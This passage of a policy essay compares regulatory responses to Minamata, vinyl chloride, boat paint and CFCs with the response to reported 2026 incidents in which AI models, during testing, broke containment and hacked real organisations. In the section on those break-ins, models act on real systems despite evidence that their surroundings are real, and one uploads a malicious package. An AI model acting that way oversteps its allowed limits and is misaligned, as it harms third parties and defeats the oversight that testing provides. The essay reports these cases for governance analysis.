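The outbreak at Minamata was larger and easier to see. Cats convulsed and died, and birds could no longer fly. According to the European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease*, doctors had identified 30 human cases, including 11 deaths, by the end of August 1956, four months after the first official report. That November, researchers at Kumamoto University blamed fish from Minamata Bay and suspected waste from a factory owned by Chisso, Japan's largest chemical manufacturer.

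Japan's Food Sanitation Act already let local governments ban the sale of contaminated food, and Shizuoka Prefecture had used it in 1950 against poisonous shellfish without knowing which poison was in them. Kumamoto Prefecture asked the health ministry for advice before using the act. The ministry replied in September 1957 that the act could not apply, because there was no clear evidence that *all* the fish in the area were poisonous.

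The official who sent that reply had gone beyond the law in another emergency by importing polio vaccine from Russia. When a lawyer later asked why he had been so much more cautious about the fish, he answered that "Chisso never existed behind the polio outbreak."

Chisso employed about a fifth of Minamata's workers and paid half the local taxes. By 1959 it made 85% of Japan's octanol, an ingredient of plastics that the country had previously imported. Trade ministry officials sent weekly demands that no one ban the factory's wastewater.

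Chisso made the investigation harder. In 1958 it moved its waste outlet from the bay to a river, which spread the poisoning along the coast. In October 1959 the director of its hospital produced the disease in a cat by feeding it factory wastewater, and the company kept the result secret. Two months later it installed a treatment system that did not remove methylmercury. It also paid victims small sums of "sympathy money" on condition that they give up further claims. Many people, including researchers, thought the matter was over.

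In 1965 a second outbreak began near another company's factory in Niigata, eventually affecting more than 1,500 people. It disproved the trade ministry's argument that similar factories had caused no disease. The government accepted the cause of both outbreaks on 26 September 1968. Chisso had stopped using the process four months earlier because it no longer needed it.

Three differences may explain why Japan was slower than the United States. In the United States, the company disclosed the deaths, and an agency devoted to worker safety decided what to do. In Japan, the company hid its evidence, and a ministry that promoted the industry could obstruct the officials responsible for health. The victims also differed in political influence, since most at Minamata were from poor fishing families. Neither the number of victims nor the lack of a legal power explains the delay. A comparison across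 two countries and 18 years cannot separate the effects of the three differences. But the 1964 bone disease occurred in the same American industry as the cancers, so it strengthens the case that disclosure and an independent agency mattered.

### Oysters and spray cans

France restricted tributyltin boat paint after a disaster that harmed oyster farming rather than people. In Arcachon Bay, oysters grew deformed shells and their young failed to survive. Annual production fell from at least 10,000 tonnes to about 3,000 in 1981. In January 1982 France banned the paint on most boats under 25 metres, although chemists could not yet reliably measure the small amounts of tributyltin in seawater. Growers could count their losses, and boat owners could return to copper paints. Young oysters survived again that year.

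Britain restricted the paints for small boats in 1987, the United States in 1988 and the European Community in 1989. Restrictions for large ships took much longer, because owners could have their ships painted abroad or register them in another country. The worldwide ban took effect in 2008, 26 years after the French rule. Countries that have joined the ban must apply it to every ship that enters their ports, including ships from countries that have not joined.

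The US state of Oregon acted first on CFCs, passing a ban on CFC spray cans in 1975, three years before the national bans in the United States, Canada and Norway. Because other uses kept growing, the bans mattered more for diplomacy than for the ozone layer. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), Norway hosted a meeting in 1980 where like-minded countries decided to press for a treaty. Officials from Canada, the United States and the Nordic countries later formed the "Toronto Group". When governments adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985, the group proposed a resolution to negotiate actual limits next.

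The early movers were partly self-interested. The Toronto Group first wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays like the ones its main members already had, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity like its own. Countries whose companies already bear the cost of a rule have a reason to want foreign competitors to bear it as well.

### How the Montreal Protocol drew in other countries

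The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs, and in products that contained them, between members and non-members. The effect grew with membership. Suppose a country gains *G* by staying outside the treaty and would lose *T* if all its trade in CFCs and CFC products stopped. If members account for a share *s* of that trade, joining pays when

*s* × *T* > *G*.

If *T* is $100 million and *G* is $40 million, the country joins once members account for more than 40% of the trade. Joining raises *s* for the countries still outside. The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 CFC manufacturers, and the United States alone made about a third of the world's supply, so a few governments could raise *s* quickly. In an essay on the treaty, Florian Jehn argues that joining became "less a choice than a necessity" once the main producing countries had signed.

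The threat was weaker for countries that could make their own CFCs, such as China and India. They joined after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, which in effect lowered *G*. By November 2023, members had contributed $5 billion. Enforcement also depended on detecting violations. In 2018 scientists noticed an unexpected rise in emissions of the banned gas CFC-11, and investigators traced it to illegal production in China.

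### The AI break-ins of 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, the first of several disclosures by AI developers. Anthropic disclosed its first three cases days later, as ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Meta had also disclosed a case by 11 August, when ABC News published *'A concern to all'* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

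Anthropic traced its incidents partly to human error. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It did not find that they had tried to hide their actions. Better isolation would have prevented these break-ins, but it would not correct a model's tendency to continue despite evidence that it is acting on real systems.

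*Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported calls for regulation and for different ways of testing within days of OpenAI's disclosure. *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (Huo, 2026) described the debate over how to regulate AI as already heated. House Democrats sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*.

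The clearest legal response came from the EU's AI Office, which questioned OpenAI and Anthropic under a law that predated the break-ins. Congress had passed no safety law for frontier developers by early December, more than four months after the first disclosure.

| | Minamata, 1956 | Vinyl chloride, 1974 | AI break-ins, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at the time | 11 deaths in four months | Four deaths in six years | Intrusions with limited damage |
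| Company's conduct | Hid its evidence | Disclosed the deaths after 14 months of secrecy about animal tests | Disclosed the break-ins |
| Authority able to act | Yes, but another ministry obstructed it | Yes, with emergency powers | In the EU; no American equivalent of OSHA |

The AI developers behaved more like Goodrich in 1974 than like Chisso. The break-ins also did far less damage than either chemical, which partly explains the milder response. But the United States has no AI regulator that can issue an emergency rule, so even after a serious accident, Congress would have to start by drafting a bill. An agency with OSHA's powers could have ordered developers to disconnect hazardous tests from the internet while it investigated.

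### Preparing before the crisis

Four months before the break-ins, Chatham House, a London think tank, published an argument for such preparation, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper, binding international rules are close to impossible under present conditions, because the United States and China want an advantage over each other and regulators have far less money and expertise than the companies. A crisis could briefly change what governments will accept, but they would then have to use whatever institutions and plans already existed.

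The paper draws on three earlier crises. In 2008 central banks and finance ministries could respond quickly because they already had the powers and staff. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day, and Britain's new cybersecurity centre coordinated the national response, though little international regulation followed. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count but produced no strong international system, because governments disputed its origin and distrusted the experts. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers, and trusted institutions already exist.

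They recommend several preparations:

- Governments should draft treaties now, with an agreed core and parts that they can adapt to the crisis.
- AI safety institutes should get formal powers in an emergency instead of only an advisory role.
- Officials should set up private channels between rival governments, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.
- Developers and governments should prepare ways to share information and shut down models quickly.

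The ozone negotiations offer a precedent for preparing rules early, since an American-led draft on HFCs was ready years before governments adopted the limits in 2016. The vinyl chloride case supports early preparation too, because OSHA's powers and Maltoni's data were already in place when the deaths became public. Minamata suggests that a crisis agency also needs protection from ministries whose job is to promote the industry, which is relevant to AI because many governments now treat it mainly as a source of growth.

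The plan has a serious weakness if governments use it as a reason to wait. The first disaster may be too large to learn from, and a lasting loss of control might leave nobody able to write the rules. Suppose one AI accident in ten were catastrophic. There would be a 90% chance that the first accident was a survivable warning, but a 35% chance that all of the first ten were. A government that needs many warnings therefore takes a much larger risk than one that acts on the first.

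Frightened governments can also adopt poor rules. In 1976 the United States vaccinated people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine harmed some of them. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that crises "have not reliably produced good governance", and drafting rules before a crisis should help. But a draft may not fit the emergency that occurs, or it may go unused. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, and many organisations hadn't installed it.

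Their three cases also cannot show that binding rules require a crisis, because all three involved one. Governments banned CFC sprays before anyone had observed ozone loss, and the EU adopted its AI Act before any of the 2026 break-ins.

### Whether California, New York or the EU can lead

American states have acted ahead of the federal government before, with mixed results. Oregon's CFC ban came shortly before a national one, but the local bans on leaded petrol in 1924 did not last. California's AI law has influenced New York's, whose final version is very similar. California also has unusual influence over AI because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. People everywhere can read the safety frameworks that developers publish to comply with Californian law. But Congress could override both state laws.

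Congress cannot override the EU's law, but Wilkinson and colleagues are sceptical of the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of EU standards to spread abroad. They argue that it has not appeared in AI yet because Europe has few frontier developers and because many countries that might have copied its law have chosen softer rules or closer ties with the United States or China.

That criticism is stronger for governments than for companies. A developer that tests a model for cyberattack risks before selling it in Europe has also tested the model it sells in Brazil. Most major developers have signed the EU's code of practice, but they can still release models later in Europe or switch on some safeguards only there. The effect outside Europe is therefore likely to be strongest for testing and weakest for limits on what users can do.

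The EU's position also differs from that of the countries that led on CFCs. The United States regulated CFCs early and was their largest producer. It is also the largest producer of frontier AI, but its federal government is resisting regulation, much as Britain and France did over CFCs. The EU can set conditions for access to its market but has little control over supply.

### Chips, and models that anyone can copy

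Control over supply is at least as concentrated in AI as it was in CFCs. A handful of companies train frontier models, most of them on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. The United States uses this concentration against China. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

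The controls seem to hurt Chinese AI developers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centres, which uses Huawei chips, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

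But Montreal's trade measures worked because a country could escape them by joining the protocol, whereas China would not get the chips by adopting stricter safeguards. So the controls give China no reason to strengthen its safeguards, though they do give it a reason to make its own chips. In December the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models. Offering chips in return for verified safety testing would be closer to the Montreal approach, but it would give up some of the military and commercial advantage that the controls are meant to protect.

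Open-weight models weaken this leverage further. A country that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol needed a fresh supply of CFCs every year, but someone who has downloaded a Chinese model needs nothing more from its developer. In the formula, *T* is close to zero for models already in circulation. Chips still limit how many copies people can run and how soon a stronger model appears. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the leading American models by only months, so chip controls can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably not prevent it.

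### The Paris Call, the Manchester Compact and a binding treaty

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed another international initiative, a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

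| | Montreal Protocol | Paris Call | Manchester Compact (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding treaty | Declaration | International principles |
| Main content | Halve CFC use by 1999 | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use |
| Largest producers | Took part | The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign | The US and China belong to the G20 |

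The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so it would be hard to show that a signatory had broken it. The shared alerts are its most useful part, since the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The Manchester Compact could reach the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. But G20 declarations do not bind members, and because the G20 works by consensus, getting both countries to agree may require very general wording.

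A binding treaty would have to overcome the same disagreement. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after countries with two-thirds of world CFC consumption had ratified it, so each member knew that most others would be bound too. A similar threshold for AI computing power could not be met without the United States, which has more than half of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Wilkinson and colleagues add that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. An agreement to report break-ins and isolate dangerous tests would need much less intrusive checks than a limit on what models can do.

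A weak first agreement can lead to a strong one. The Vienna Convention contained no limits on CFCs either, but it required its members to cooperate. The resolution adopted with it called for a conference on limits, in 1987 if possible. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that September, 30 months after Vienna. If Britain cannot get limits into the Manchester Compact, it could at least ask the G20 to set a date for negotiating them.
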